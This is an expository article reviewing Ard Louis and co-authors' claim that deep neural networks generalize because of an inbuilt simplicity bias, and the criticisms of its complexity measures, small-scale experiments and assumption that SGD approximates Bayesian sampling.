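# Criticisms of Ard Louis's simplicity bias account of why deep networks generalize

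## What Louis and his co-authors claim

The Oxford theoretical physicist Ard Louis and his co-authors use "simplicity bias" to mean the tendency of a deep neural network with randomly drawn parameters to compute simple functions far more often than complex ones. A deep neural network is a program built from layers of simple units, and its parameters, mostly the weights on the connections between units, determine its output for each input. Louis's group claims that simplicity bias exists before any training and is the main reason such networks generalize, meaning that they predict well on inputs they were not trained on. Researchers usually measure this by the generalization error, the fraction of predictions on those inputs that are wrong. Other researchers dispute how the group measures simplicity, whether its mathematics describes trained networks, and whether a bias toward simplicity helps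 at all.

Networks in practical use often have many more parameters than training examples. According to standard statistical teaching, such models overfit, as when a curve with enough adjustable coefficients passes through every data point but swings wildly in between. Louis illustrates the problem in his seminar slides, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, with a doctor's decision table. The answers to seven yes-or-no questions (fever, cough, lost sense of smell and so on) determine whether to send the patient to hospital. There are 2^7 = 128 possible patients, and so 2^128 possible tables, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If the doctor reveals the decisions for 64 of the patients, 2^64 tables (about 18 billion billion) match all of them, but only about one in 220 billion of those tables gets fewer than seven of the remaining patients wrong. If a network can represent every table,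 training could in principle produce any of the matching ones. Yet when the doctor's rule is fairly simple, training finds one this accurate far more often than picking a matching table at random would.

Louis and his co-authors developed their account over several papers. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derived a general link between how complex an output is and how often random inputs produce it, and tested it on systems from RNA folding to a model of financial trading. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018; formally published 2019) applied the idea to neural networks. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2021) compared trained networks with randomly sampled ones. *Deep neural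 networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) argued that the bias is just strong enough to offset the large number of complex functions.

### From parameters to functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues treat a network as a map from each complete setting of its parameters to the function it computes with that setting. They call this the parameter-function map. A function here is a list of answers, one for each item in some finite set, such as the 128 rows of the doctor's table or a collection of training and test images. Many parameter settings give the same list, and some lists come from far more settings than others.

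The prior over functions, P(f), captures this variation. It is the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes the function f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

Here θ stands for all the parameters, M for the parameter-function map and p for the distribution of the random parameters, usually a Gaussian. The bracketed term equals 1 when the network with parameters θ computes f and 0 otherwise, so the integral measures the share of parameter space that yields f. This definition does not involve training. For a small network, one can estimate the integral by drawing random parameters millions of times and counting how often the network computes f.

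### Where the bound comes from

The group takes its notion of simplicity from algorithmic information theory, where the Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low K because a one-line loop can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has K near a million because no program much shorter than the record itself can produce it. No algorithm can compute K for every object, so the group uses computable substitutes, mainly Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct patterns encountered when reading a string.

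The coding theorem relates K to probability. If a universal computer, which can run any program, receives random bits as input, a particular program of L bits occurs with probability 2^(−L). An output whose shortest program has K bits therefore appears with probability at least 2^(−K). Leonid Levin later proved that the true probability exceeds this lower bound by at most a constant factor.

Neural networks are not universal computers, so Dingle and colleagues derived a weaker result for ordinary computable maps. Take the map and the size of its input set as given. One can then run through every input, tabulate how often each output x occurs, and assign x a code word of about −log2 P(x) bits, so that common outputs get short names. The code word plus this fixed procedure amounts to a description of x. The complexity of x, given the map, therefore cannot exceed −log2 P(x) by more than a constant,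 and any highly probable output must have a short description. If the map itself takes few bits to specify, knowing it hardly shortens the description of a complex output, and the map drops out of the formula. Applied to networks, with a computable measure in place of true Kolmogorov complexity, the result is the simplicity bias bound:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

The constants a and b depend on the map but not on f. Using an approximation with fitted constants in place of the true K is a working assumption that Dingle and colleagues supported with examples.

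They also require the map to be simple and nonlinear, to have many outputs and far more inputs than outputs, and not to produce mainly pseudorandom strings, which look complex to a compression program although a short program generates them. They illustrate the need for a simple map with a counterexample, in which they filled a 32 × 32 matrix with random entries of +1 and −1, multiplied input strings by it and thresholded the results to zeros and ones. Some outputs were far more common than others, but the common ones were no simpler, because the random matrix itself takes so many bits to describe. In the parameter-function map, the weights are the inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the map itself is therefore a short procedure, which loads a list of numbers into a given architecture and evaluates the resulting network on each of the network's inputs.

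The bound only sets an upper limit on each output's probability. A map that produced every output equally often would satisfy it, and Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the theory predicts what form a bias will take if there is one, but does not prove that any map is biased. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* gives examples of simple outputs with probabilities far below the limit in several maps, including a perceptron, the most basic kind of neural network. Dingle and colleagues still expect outputs found by random sampling to lie fairly close to the limit, since sampling favours the probable ones.

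### How the bias offsets the number of complex functions

Even with a bias towards simple functions, a random network could still compute a complex function nearly every time, because complex functions are so numerous. About 2^K functions have complexity K. In an article for the University of Oxford, Louis illustrates this growth with strings of a given length, half of which compress by at most one bit and three quarters by at most two. A learner that was equally likely to choose any function fitting its training data would almost always choose a complex one and predict no better than chance on new data.

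Mingard, Rees and colleagues therefore look at the prior over complexity, P(K), the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes some function of complexity K, summed over all such functions. If each of the 2^K functions at complexity K has probability of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel:

P(K) ≈ 2^K × 2^(−K) = constant

A random network is then about as likely to compute a function of complexity 20 as one of complexity 100. This claim is much stronger than the 2018 bound, which only keeps probabilities below a curve shaped roughly like 2^(−K). It requires the probabilities to be close to 2^(−K) and the exponent to match the rate at which the number of functions grows with complexity. Louis and his co-authors rely on measurements to support this, mainly on small networks computing seven-input Boolean functions like the doctor's table.

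Small departures from the exact exponent add up. If each function of complexity K has probability proportional to 2^(−αK), the functions at that complexity have a combined probability proportional to 2^((1−α)K). The ratio of the combined probability at K = 100 to that at K = 0 is therefore 2^(100(1−α)).

| α | One function at K = 100, relative to one at K = 0 | All functions at K = 100 together, relative to K = 0 |
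|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2^(−110) | 2^(−10), about 1/1,000 |
| 1 | 2^(−100) | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2^(−90) | 2^10, about 1,000 |
| 0 (no bias) | 1 | 2^100, about 10^30 |

With α = 0.9, the preference for simplicity is still very strong by most people's standards, since any single complex function is about 10^27 times less likely than the simplest one. Together, though, the complex functions are about 1,000 times more likely than the simplest one. Mingard, Rees and colleagues infer that a general bias towards simplicity is not enough and that its strength matters. When they weakened the bias in their networks by raising the weight scale (the spread of the random initial weights), predictions on simple targets got worse. They could not strengthen the bias significantly, but they expect that too strong a bias would keep networks from learning complex functions.

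Training data enter through Bayes' rule. If parameters are drawn at random and only the draws that fit every training example are kept, the resulting distribution over functions is the Bayesian posterior. A function that fits the training set S has posterior probability P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit, and every other function has probability zero. Functions that fit therefore keep their relative prior odds. Since a function with error rate ε fits m random examples with probability (1−ε)^m, Louis and his co-authors approximate the posterior weight at complexity K by P(K) × (1−ε(K))^m, where ε(K) stands for the lowest error rates available at that complexity. The second factor alone determines where the weight falls if P(K) is flat, but if P(K) increases with K, complex functions start with an advantage that the training examples must overcome.

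The quantity P(S) also yields a guarantee on the error. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a theorem from the PAC-Bayes branch of learning theory, by which, with probability at least 1−δ over the choice of m training examples, the expected error ε of a function drawn from the posterior satisfies

−ln(1−ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m−1)

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed error is below 10 per cent if a random network fits all the labels with probability e^(−1000), even though that probability has more than 400 zeros after the decimal point. If the network fits them only as often as coin flips would, with probability 2^(−10,000), the guaranteed error is 50 per cent, which makes the guarantee worthless for a yes-or-no task. A prior that gives the observed labels far more probability than chance would is enough for good generalization, however many parameters the network has.

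### Four premises

To get from this mathematics to the success of real networks, the argument needs four premises. Each could fail while the others hold.

- The prior favours simple functions. Theory supplies a ceiling on P(f), and the evidence that networks are strongly biased comes from sampling them.
- The complexity measure tracks real simplicity. Kolmogorov complexity is out of reach, and Valle Pérez and colleagues leave open which of the computable measures best captures regularity in the world.
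- Stochastic gradient descent roughly samples from the Bayesian posterior. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual training method, which adjusts parameters step by step to reduce error on small batches of data. Nobody trains a large network by drawing random parameters until a set happens to fit. Valle Pérez and colleagues introduced this premise as an informal assumption and singled it out as the one most in need of further work. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues later tested it and found close agreement "to first order".
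- Real data are simple. Averaged over all possible target functions, no learner beats guessing, so a bias towards simplicity pays only if the targets people care about are themselves simple.

For networks of realistic size, P(f) is too small to estimate by counting, so the group tests the premise about SGD using Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the outputs at any finite set of inputs jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, with correlations set by a formula called the kernel. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, the outputs of a randomly initialized network follow such a process exactly. This process is called the neural network Gaussian process, and it allows the group to calculate or approximate the posterior. However, the calculation leaves out feature learning, the change in a network's internal representations as it trains,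 because this change does not occur in the infinite-width limit.

### First-order and second-order questions

Most of the group's replies to critics rest on a distinction between two questions. The first-order question is why models with enough capacity to fit almost anything generalize at all. Mingard, Rees and colleagues trace it to the statistician Leo Breiman, who asked in 1995 why heavily parameterized networks do not overfit. The second-order question is how to improve a network that already generalizes reasonably well, such as by changing its architecture, training settings or data. Simplicity bias is an answer to the first-order question only. Gaussian processes and related kernel methods also have very high capacity and generalize well on standard image sets. If they do so without feature learning, then feature learning cannot be what keeps high-capacity models in general from overfitting.

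In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, Reviewer 4 doubted that the first-order question was still open. The reviewer held that theorists already understood it relatively well for infinitely wide networks, where kernel theory predicts good generalization whenever the patterns a kernel favours match the target. Louis and his co-authors replied in the revised paper that such theories measure how well the bias must match the task, but do not explain where the bias comes from or why it so often matches real data. The reviewer accepted this and recommended publication.

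The distinction narrows the claim, and over time the group has attributed more to second-order effects. In 2018 Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote that most practical tricks improve accuracy by a few per cent. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), the preprint of the 2025 paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues conceded that their methods were unlikely to explain how feature learning improves generalization. In the published version they go further, saying that feature learning probably does much to explain why deep networks beat other methods on large datasets, and that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 likely comes from biases that training introduces. The objection that simplicity bias cannot explain why one good architecture outperforms another therefore does not address the claim. Evidence that a network's basic ability to generalize comes from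 training, with the prior contributing little, would count directly against it.

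## Does the evidence measure simplicity, and does it reach beyond small problems?

Most of the evidence that networks have the right strength of simplicity bias comes from one small system. Mingard and colleagues studied a fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, with seven yes-or-no inputs and ten layers of 40 units. The units used tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. The network's answers to the 128 possible inputs, listed in order, form a string of zeros and ones, and the network can provably produce all 2^128 such strings. They estimated P(f) from 10^8 random draws of the weights, at weight scales σ_w from 1 to 8. They also trained networks from 1,000 random starting points on 64 of the inputs, stopped each run when the network made no training errors, and measured its error on the other 64.

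### Turning the bias down

The idea of varying σ_w comes from a criticism of the group's 2018 paper. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, pointed out that the original experiments used only ReLU units, which pass positive signals unchanged and block negative ones. They drew 10,000 random networks with two hidden layers of 40 units. With ReLU units, one function made up more than 10 per cent of the sample. With erf units, which behave much like tanh, and a weight variance σ_w² of 4, no function appeared twice.

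Yang and Salman's stronger argument concerns infinitely wide networks, because a sample of 10,000 is too small to distinguish a weak bias from none. Any function of yes-or-no inputs is a sum of components of different degrees. A constant has degree 0, and a component that depends on the product of k input bits (coded as +1 and −1) has degree k. Yang and Salman treated low degree as simple and calculated how much of a random network's variation falls at each degree. In a ReLU network with two hidden layers, constants accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variation. In a 32-layer erf network with σ_w² = 4 and no bias terms, the even-degree components vanished and all the odd-degree components had the same weight. Apart from its restriction to odd functions, whose output flips when all the inputs flip, this network has no simplicity bias. Yang and Salman did prove a general rule that a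 component's weight never increases with degree among the even degrees or among the odd ones, but they call it very weak, since equal weights satisfy it.

Deep networks of this kind with large weights are in what physicists call the chaotic regime, where nearby inputs produce unrelated outputs. Mingard and colleagues used this regime to test the effect of weakening the simplicity bias in networks with tanh units. Earlier studies, including their own, could not change the bias much, so they could not rule out that some other property of networks was responsible for good generalization. At σ_w = 1 the prior over complexity, P(K), was nearly flat, and the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target. At σ_w = 8 complex functions dominated P(K), and training typically found functions more complex than the target. Errors on simple targets were much higher than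 at σ_w = 1, while both networks did badly on very complex targets. In 10^4 samples for one target, with 100 training inputs, they found no solution of complexity below about 70 at σ_w = 8, and none above about 70 at σ_w = 1.

The σ_w = 8 network is still strongly biased toward individual simple functions. The authors estimate that it produces the simplest functions about 10^25 times as often as the average function, though they had to extrapolate because no function appeared more than once in 10^8 draws from this network. Most of its output is nevertheless complex, so the higher probability of each simple function does not make a simple outcome likely here.

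Measuring P(K) avoids that inference, but even the flat P(K) at σ_w = 1 does not favour simple outcomes before training. Simple outcomes become likely only when the training data rule out most alternatives.

### Does the weight scale change only the prior?

The test works only if σ_w affects generalization through the prior alone, but σ_w could also affect training. Yang and Salman distinguish the kernel that describes a wide network at initialization from the neural tangent kernel, which describes how such a network changes when all its weights are trained. The parameter σ_w appears in the formulas for both.

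Two features of the experiment count against this explanation. First, every network in the comparison reached zero training error, so a failure to fit the training data cannot explain why the σ_w = 8 networks did worse. Second, Mingard and colleagues calculated the approximate posterior P(K) × (1−ε(K))^m using only the untrained network's P(K) and the target function. The result matched the main trends in the complexity of the functions that trained networks found, at both σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8. One reviewer for the journal twice asked for a statistical test of the match, and the authors eventually added several.

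ReLU networks provide a further check because raising σ_w barely changes their prior. If σ_w affects generalization only through the prior, ReLU networks should continue to generalize well as it rises. According to the authors' replies in the *Peer Review File*, they do when trained with cross-entropy loss, which was used for the main results. With mean squared error, however, a larger σ_w worsened generalization in both tanh and ReLU networks. Because the ReLU prior barely changed, some of the worsening must have come through training. The authors attribute the difference between the losses to the scale of the last layer, which matters more when the outputs have to match numerical targets. The σ_w experiment is therefore good evidence about the prior under cross-entropy loss, but much weaker evidence under mean squared error.

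Reviewer 4 also asked why the experiments started at σ_w = 1 and where chaos begins. The authors replied that the transition lies at σ_w = 1 in infinitely deep tanh networks but is gradual at ten layers. They added runs with smaller weights and found that P(K) was still roughly flat below σ_w = 1 and departed noticeably from flat only at about 1.5, so the flat prior does not depend on tuning σ_w to a special value. People rarely train networks in the chaotic regime, so Yang and Salman's result shows that simplicity bias is not universal, but it does not show that ordinary networks lack it.

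### How Lempel-Ziv complexity scores a function

All of these results express complexity on the Lempel-Ziv scale. For a string x of n zeros and ones, the group uses

K(x) = log2(n), if x is all zeros or all ones

K(x) = log2(n) × [N(x) + N(x reversed)] / 2, otherwise

Here N counts the "words" in the string. Reading from the left, a word ends as soon as it forms a pattern that has not occurred before. For 128 bits, log2(n) is 7, so the string of all zeros scores 7. The string 0101... splits into 0, 1 and the remainder, which only repeats what came before. It also has three words when read backwards, so it scores 7 × 3 = 21. The highest score the authors saw among randomly chosen strings was 179.

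The score depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, which is not a property of the function, as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledged in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. The group lists inputs in binary counting order. In the 2023 preprint of the later paper, Mingard and colleagues argue that a much more complicated order would distort the measure, since describing the order would take extra bits. This is a fair answer to proposals to scramble the list, but binary counting also introduces some unevenness. A function that copies the first or last of the seven input bits scores 21, and one that copies any of the other five scores 28, although a fully connected network with random weights produces all seven equally often. An error of this size matters little on a scale from 7 to 179.

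Lempel-Ziv distorts high complexities more seriously. A program slightly longer than a 128-bit string can always print it, so the string's true complexity cannot be far above 128, but Lempel-Ziv scores do go far above 128. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that the measure stretches high complexities and consider this harmless because they are mostly interested in lower ones. But stretching part of the scale spreads the same probability over more values, so whether P(K) looks flat depends partly on the scale.

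The preprint compares P(K) on three scales: Lempel-Ziv complexity, entropy (how evenly a function's answers divide between 0 and 1) and Boolean complexity (the size of the smallest logical expression for the function in certain standard forms). The plots differ in detail, but on all three scales the σ_w = 8 network is much closer to random strings than the σ_w = 1 network is. The cancellation argument needs the near-flatness, which the preprint states only for Lempel-Ziv complexity.

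### Simple or merely lopsided?

A network that tends to give the same answer to almost every input will look biased towards simplicity, because the functions it produces have low Lempel-Ziv complexity as well as low entropy. In *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?*, Pointing (2024) found this problem in neural networks built from quantum circuits. With two of the four ways of feeding data into the circuits, the networks appeared to favour simple functions by the Lempel-Ziv measure. But after training, these networks predicted poorly on targets such as 0101..., which is simple but has equal numbers of zeros and ones. They were biased only towards functions that give mostly one answer, which Pointing calls a trivial bias. Pointing recommends measuring both entropy and complexity, and accepts that ordinary deep networks have a real bias towards low complexity.

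The same worry applies to part of the group's own evidence. Mingard and colleagues made the targets for their main graph of error against complexity by shuffling strings with a fixed number of ones, and they note that this method heavily favours low entropy among the simple targets. A network can score well on a target that is nearly all zeros by always answering 0. Other experiments avoid the problem by using short patterns repeated many times, and the σ_w = 1 network learned a balanced target of this kind. The preprint also cites an earlier result from the group that random networks produce 0101... much more often than the average function with equal numbers of zeros and ones, so lopsidedness explains only some of the bias.

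### Simple functions that networks rarely produce

The upper bound on P(f) allows simple functions to be rare, and some are. The clearest examples in the preprint involve five input bits, so each function is a string of n = 32 answers. One target repeats 0011 eight times, which copies the fourth input bit. Another, XNOR, repeats 1001 eight times, which checks whether the fourth and fifth bits are equal. The first string splits into the words 0, 01, 10 and the remainder, and the second into 1, 0, 01 and the remainder. Both have four words in either direction, and log2(n) is 5, so both score 20. Even so, XNOR never appeared in 10^8 random draws. A third target, parity, depends on whether the number of ones in the input is even or odd. The authors trained the σ_w = 1 network on 16 of the 32 inputs for each target.

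| Function of five bits | Lempel-Ziv score | Degree | Result of training at σ_w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the fourth bit | 20 | 1 | Learned |
| Fourth and fifth bits equal (XNOR) | 20 | 2 | Generalized poorly |
| Parity of all five bits | 45 | 5 | Worse than random guessing |

XNOR and parity both cause trouble for the account. XNOR scores as simple, but the network hardly ever produces it. Parity scores as complex, so a bias towards low Lempel-Ziv complexity correctly predicts the network's difficulty with it. But the theory depends on Kolmogorov complexity, and a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity would favour parity, because a very short program can count the ones and check whether the total is even.

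The degree used by Yang and Salman puts the three functions in the same order as the training results. So does sensitivity, the number of input bits that change the answer when flipped, which equals the degree for these functions. Three functions on five bits are weak evidence, and Mingard and colleagues warn that Lempel-Ziv scores become less reliable on such short strings. Still, the examples fit the possibility that networks are biased towards functions whose output changes little from one input to the next, and that functions with short descriptions often have this property, but not because their descriptions are short.

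Louis and his co-authors explain simple but improbable outputs with a theory from their earlier work on other input-output maps. Such outputs must come from inputs that are simpler than average. In a network the inputs are the weights, and most settings of the weights are complex, so few can produce these outputs. Together, the simple but improbable functions can therefore take up only a small share of the prior. The original argument was for discrete inputs, but Louis and his co-authors say it also holds if the weights are rounded to finite precision. The argument limits how often a random network computes these functions, but not how often people want to learn them, and a target that depends on whether two things match is not unusual.

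More training data can overcome the handicap. With seven input bits and 100 of the 128 possible inputs used for training, the σ_w = 1 network generalized well on both 1001... and parity. The authors suggest that the large training set may be part of the reason.

Their broader defence is that the measures agree with one another. In 2018 the group found that P(f) also correlates with the size of the smallest Boolean expression and with two measures based on sensitivity. The preprint also cites a 2022 study in which Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues found that sensitivity correlates with other complexity measures in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and in LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences. This agreement makes it unlikely that the bias is a quirk of Lempel-Ziv compression. But measures that agree on average can still disagree sharply on particular functions,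 as they do on XNOR. Ranking functions by how often they appear is enough to show a strong bias, without any complexity measure. The measures are needed for the further claim that the frequent functions have short descriptions.

### From seven bits to images

The most hostile response to the 2025 paper concerned its scale. In the *Peer Review File*, Reviewer 2 called the seven-bit, ten-layer, width-40 setting "extremely unrealistic" and proposed that the title should mention only networks of that size. The reviewer also doubted that Boolean functions have anything to do with what neural networks learn, and twice recommended rejecting the paper. Reviewer 3 praised the choice of a toy problem that researchers can control finely, but asked that the paper feature its larger experiments more prominently. Reviewer 4, whom the editor brought in to assess the dispute, found the Boolean analysis sound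 and said Reviewer 2's report lacked scientific content.

Louis and his co-authors mainly defended the seven-bit problem by comparing it to the Ising model, a drastically simplified model of a magnet in which each atom points up or down and interacts only with its neighbours. Physicists learned a great deal about real magnets from it. They argued that the seven-bit problem likewise keeps the feature that needs explaining, since far more functions fit the training data than generalize, and the same network overfits when σ_w is large. They added that posteriors calculated for infinitely wide networks looked much the same.

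This answers the complaint that the problem is too small to show overfitting, but it does not establish that the explanation carries over to large networks. Physicists take the Ising model seriously because some of its quantitative predictions hold in real materials, whatever their details. The corresponding prediction here is that the prior falls with complexity at the right rate to offset the number of complex functions, and researchers would have to check this in larger systems.

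In response to Reviewer 2, the authors added an experiment with 128 input bits, which allow about 3 × 10^38 different inputs and 2^(2^128) functions. An ordinary network generalized on simple targets and failed on complex ones. Networks with a slightly larger σ_w, which weakens the bias, did not generalize at all. Weakening the bias therefore still hurts generalization when there are far more possible functions, and the effect looks even stronger. But a function's outputs on 3 × 10^38 inputs are too many to list, so the authors could not compute P(K) over complete functions as they had for seven bits. The experiment supports the prediction about generalization but does not test the rate of cancellation.

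Mingard and colleagues also trained fully connected tanh networks of width 200 on 1,000 images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and 5,000 from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) until the networks classified every training image correctly. Errors on new images rose with σ_w and with depth, both of which make a network more chaotic. They then replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones to make the target more complex. As in the Boolean experiments, the more strongly biased networks did much better with clean labels, and their advantage shrank as 25 and then 50 per cent of the labels were corrupted.

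Lempel-Ziv complexity is of little use for images, which have no natural order, so the authors used the critical sample ratio. For each image in a sample, they searched a small box around it for another input that the network classifies differently. The ratio is the fraction of images for which such an input exists. In 20,000 random draws of a ten-layer network, raising σ_w from 1 to 2 made high ratios far more probable. In 2018 the group had found that the ratio correlates closely with probability in a four-layer convolutional network, a type designed for images, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

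The critical sample ratio is a weak substitute for description length, though, especially in the σ_w experiments. In a chaotic network, nearby inputs produce unrelated outputs, and the ratio measures almost exactly that. It would rise with σ_w whether or not the functions had longer descriptions. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that, to their knowledge, nobody had compared complexity measures on popular image datasets as they had on Boolean functions. The image systems were also too big for them to calculate the likelihoods, so they could not repeat the step in which the prior predicted the outcome of training. Their case that the same principles apply to images relies on the similarity of the patterns.

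## Do random sampling and Gaussian processes describe trained networks?

For image data, the group tested the link between the prior and training without measuring complexity. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues compared how often training finds individual functions with how often random sampling would find them. Close agreement between the two probabilities would mean that the bias that makes the network generalize exists before training, while a large difference would mean that SGD adds an important bias of its own.

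### Counting functions one by one

The main experiment used MNIST digits, sorted into even and odd, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images. Every network counted had fitted all the training images, so its answers on the 100 test images were enough to identify its function. There are 2^100 possible functions, or about 10^30. More than half of them get between 47 and 53 test images wrong, and only about one in 10^25 gets three or fewer wrong.

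To estimate how often SGD finds each function, the authors drew random starting weights, trained the network until it first classified every training image correctly, and recorded its 100 answers. They did this a million times and counted how often each list of answers came up.

They estimated the Bayesian probability with the neural network Gaussian process. For mean squared error loss, a formula gives the exact posterior of this process over the outputs for the test images. They drew a million samples from it, converted each output to "even" or "odd" by its sign, and counted the lists again. Cross-entropy loss has no such formula, so they used an approximation called expectation propagation.

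For a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and mean squared error, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the probability under both methods. The paper reports reasonable to strong correlations for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, an LSTM on film reviews, a fully connected network on a small ionosphere dataset, and several variants of SGD.

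The agreement was much weaker when they randomized 20 per cent of the MNIST training labels:

| | Clean labels, 100 test images | 20 per cent random labels, 50 test images |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, Gaussian process | 1.61% | 5.80% |
| Average error, trained networks | 1.88% | 13.4% |
| Share of Gaussian process samples whose function training also found | 99.96% | 99.3% |
| Share of training runs whose function the Gaussian process also found | 97.70% | 24.3% |

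With noisy labels, training still found nearly all the functions to which the Gaussian process gives high probability. But three quarters of the runs ended at other functions, and the trained networks made more than twice as many errors as the Gaussian process.

Mingard and colleagues explain both results in terms of basins in a landscape. A function's Bayesian probability is the share of weight space that computes it, counting only weights that fit the data. Its SGD probability is the share of starting points from which training reaches it. If the Bayesian probability varies over many orders of magnitude, the SGD probability will probably follow it, because training is unlikely to miss a very large region. Louis had earlier found a similar effect in evolution, where populations tend to reach the RNA structures that random sampling produces most often. The argument is informal, but it implies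 that the agreement should fail when labels are noisy, because noise makes the differences in volume smaller and other influences on training then matter more.

The clean-label result is also a less demanding test than the number of functions suggests. The authors found that errors on different test images are nearly independent, so multiplying the error rates for individual images gives a good estimate of a function's probability. Matching the probabilities of hundreds of functions therefore mostly requires matching two lists of 100 error rates. Two quite different classifiers might have similar error rates on many of the images, because some handwritten digits are hard for any method to read.

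The method is also biased towards easy tasks, because researchers can estimate a function's probability only if it turns up repeatedly. For the film reviews, the authors removed the most common words partly to make sure functions would recur. They acknowledge that the optimizer may have a larger effect on tasks with higher error.

### Predicting how complex the learned function will be

The 2025 paper's prediction for the seven-bit networks is coarser, because it covers how complex the learned functions will be but not which functions they are. Mingard and colleagues obtained it from the approximate posterior P(K) × (1−ε(K))^m, in which the second factor reflects how likely a function with error ε is to fit m training examples. With m = 64, this factor is about 0.6 for a function that is wrong on one of the 128 inputs and about 0.001 for a function that is wrong on 13 of them.

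An exact prediction would require summing P(f)(1−ε)^m over every function of a given complexity, and there are far too many to do this. Mingard and colleagues instead took the five functions with the lowest error at each complexity K and multiplied their average (1−ε)^m by P(K). This treats all functions of complexity K as if they fitted the data as well as the best five, when most fit much worse. In the 2023 preprint, they call the approximation "rather crude" but defend it on the grounds that using the best one or the best fifty functions made little difference, and that the predicted histograms resembled those from 1,000 training runs for both simple and complex targets.

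The published paper calls the prediction accurate and its performance remarkable. The *Peer Review File* shows that the authors added statistical tests of the match, and a comparison of averages and standard deviations, only after Reviewer 3 had asked twice. Even a perfect match would not show that a network gives the right answers, because it can find a function of the right complexity that gives the wrong ones.

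### Finite networks and infinite ones

A Gaussian process is an exact description of a random network only when the network's layers are infinitely wide. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) object in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that the 2021 argument by Mingard and colleagues depends on strong assumptions of this kind, which do not carry over directly to finite, practical networks. Mingard and colleagues deliberately used wide layers to stay close to the infinite limit, so the close agreement they found comes from networks for which the approximation should work well.

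The 2025 paper checks whether a Gaussian process matches trained networks on the seven-bit problem. The authors froze every layer except the last of a ten-layer network of width 16,384 at its random starting values, then trained the last layer with mean squared error until the loss was close to zero. The network's output is linear in the trained weights, and theorists have proved that training a linear model from a Gaussian random start draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. This very wide network can therefore stand in for the Gaussian process. The complexities of the functions it learned closely matched those of the functions learned by fully trained networks of width 64, for three targets and three training set sizes.

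This is good evidence that width has little effect on the complexity of what a network learns on this problem. But it covers only mean squared error, and the group's main results use cross-entropy. The two losses sometimes give different results, as they did in the experiments with larger σ_w in ReLU networks. On images, the 2021 comparison also showed more scatter under cross-entropy than under mean squared error. The authors suspect that the expectation propagation approximation caused the extra scatter, but they had no exact calculation to check it against. They also mention a 2020 study by Wenzel and colleagues, which used Monte Carlo sampling to approximate finite-width Bayesian networks and found larger differences from SGD.

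### What the optimizer adds

Training settings affect how well a network generalizes. In the 2021 study, networks trained on MNIST with cross-entropy and Adam, a popular variant of SGD, had an average error of 1.13 per cent with batches of 32 images, 2.20 per cent with 128 and 2.67 per cent with 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at 512 reduced the error to 2.14 per cent. With mean squared error instead of cross-entropy, larger batches generalized better. Mingard and colleagues treat these effects as second-order. An error that more than doubles is important to anyone building a classifier, but guessing would get half the images wrong, and all these settings kept the error below 3 per cent.

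Results on the maximum margin are harder to dismiss. If one straight boundary can separate two classes, many others usually can too. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a linear model converges to the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples. This bias comes from the training method, and if something similar holds in deep networks, it could help answer the first-order question. In the *Supplementary Information* to the 2025 paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues acknowledge a large and sophisticated literature that looks for the answer in the training method.

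They give two pieces of evidence against it. First, networks trained on all the data at once, without the randomness of small batches, reach nearly the same accuracy. This rules out the noise in SGD as the main cause, but not gradient descent itself, and the margin result does not depend on noise. Second, Gaussian processes generalize nearly as well as trained networks without any tuning of SGD. This bears more directly on the margin, but only to the extent that infinitely wide networks behave like finite ones.

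A result from 2021 also supports the group's position. Networks need continued training to converge to the maximum margin, and the group stopped most of its runs as soon as the network fitted the data. In one experiment, however, the group kept training for 64 passes through the data after the error had reached zero, and the function probabilities still correlated closely with those from the Gaussian process.

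According to Mingard and colleagues, anyone who claims that a special property of SGD solves the first-order problem would have to show that other ways of fitting the data lead to functions that generalize significantly less well.

### Fitting the data without gradients

The simplest alternative to SGD is "Guess and Check", which draws random weights until a network fits the training data. This samples directly from the Bayesian posterior, at finite width and without a Gaussian process. Chiang and colleagues used it to support what they call the volume hypothesis, which holds that solutions that generalize well fill more of weight space than those that generalize badly. According to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), Chiang and colleagues found that such methods generalize much like gradient descent, at least on very simple tasks.

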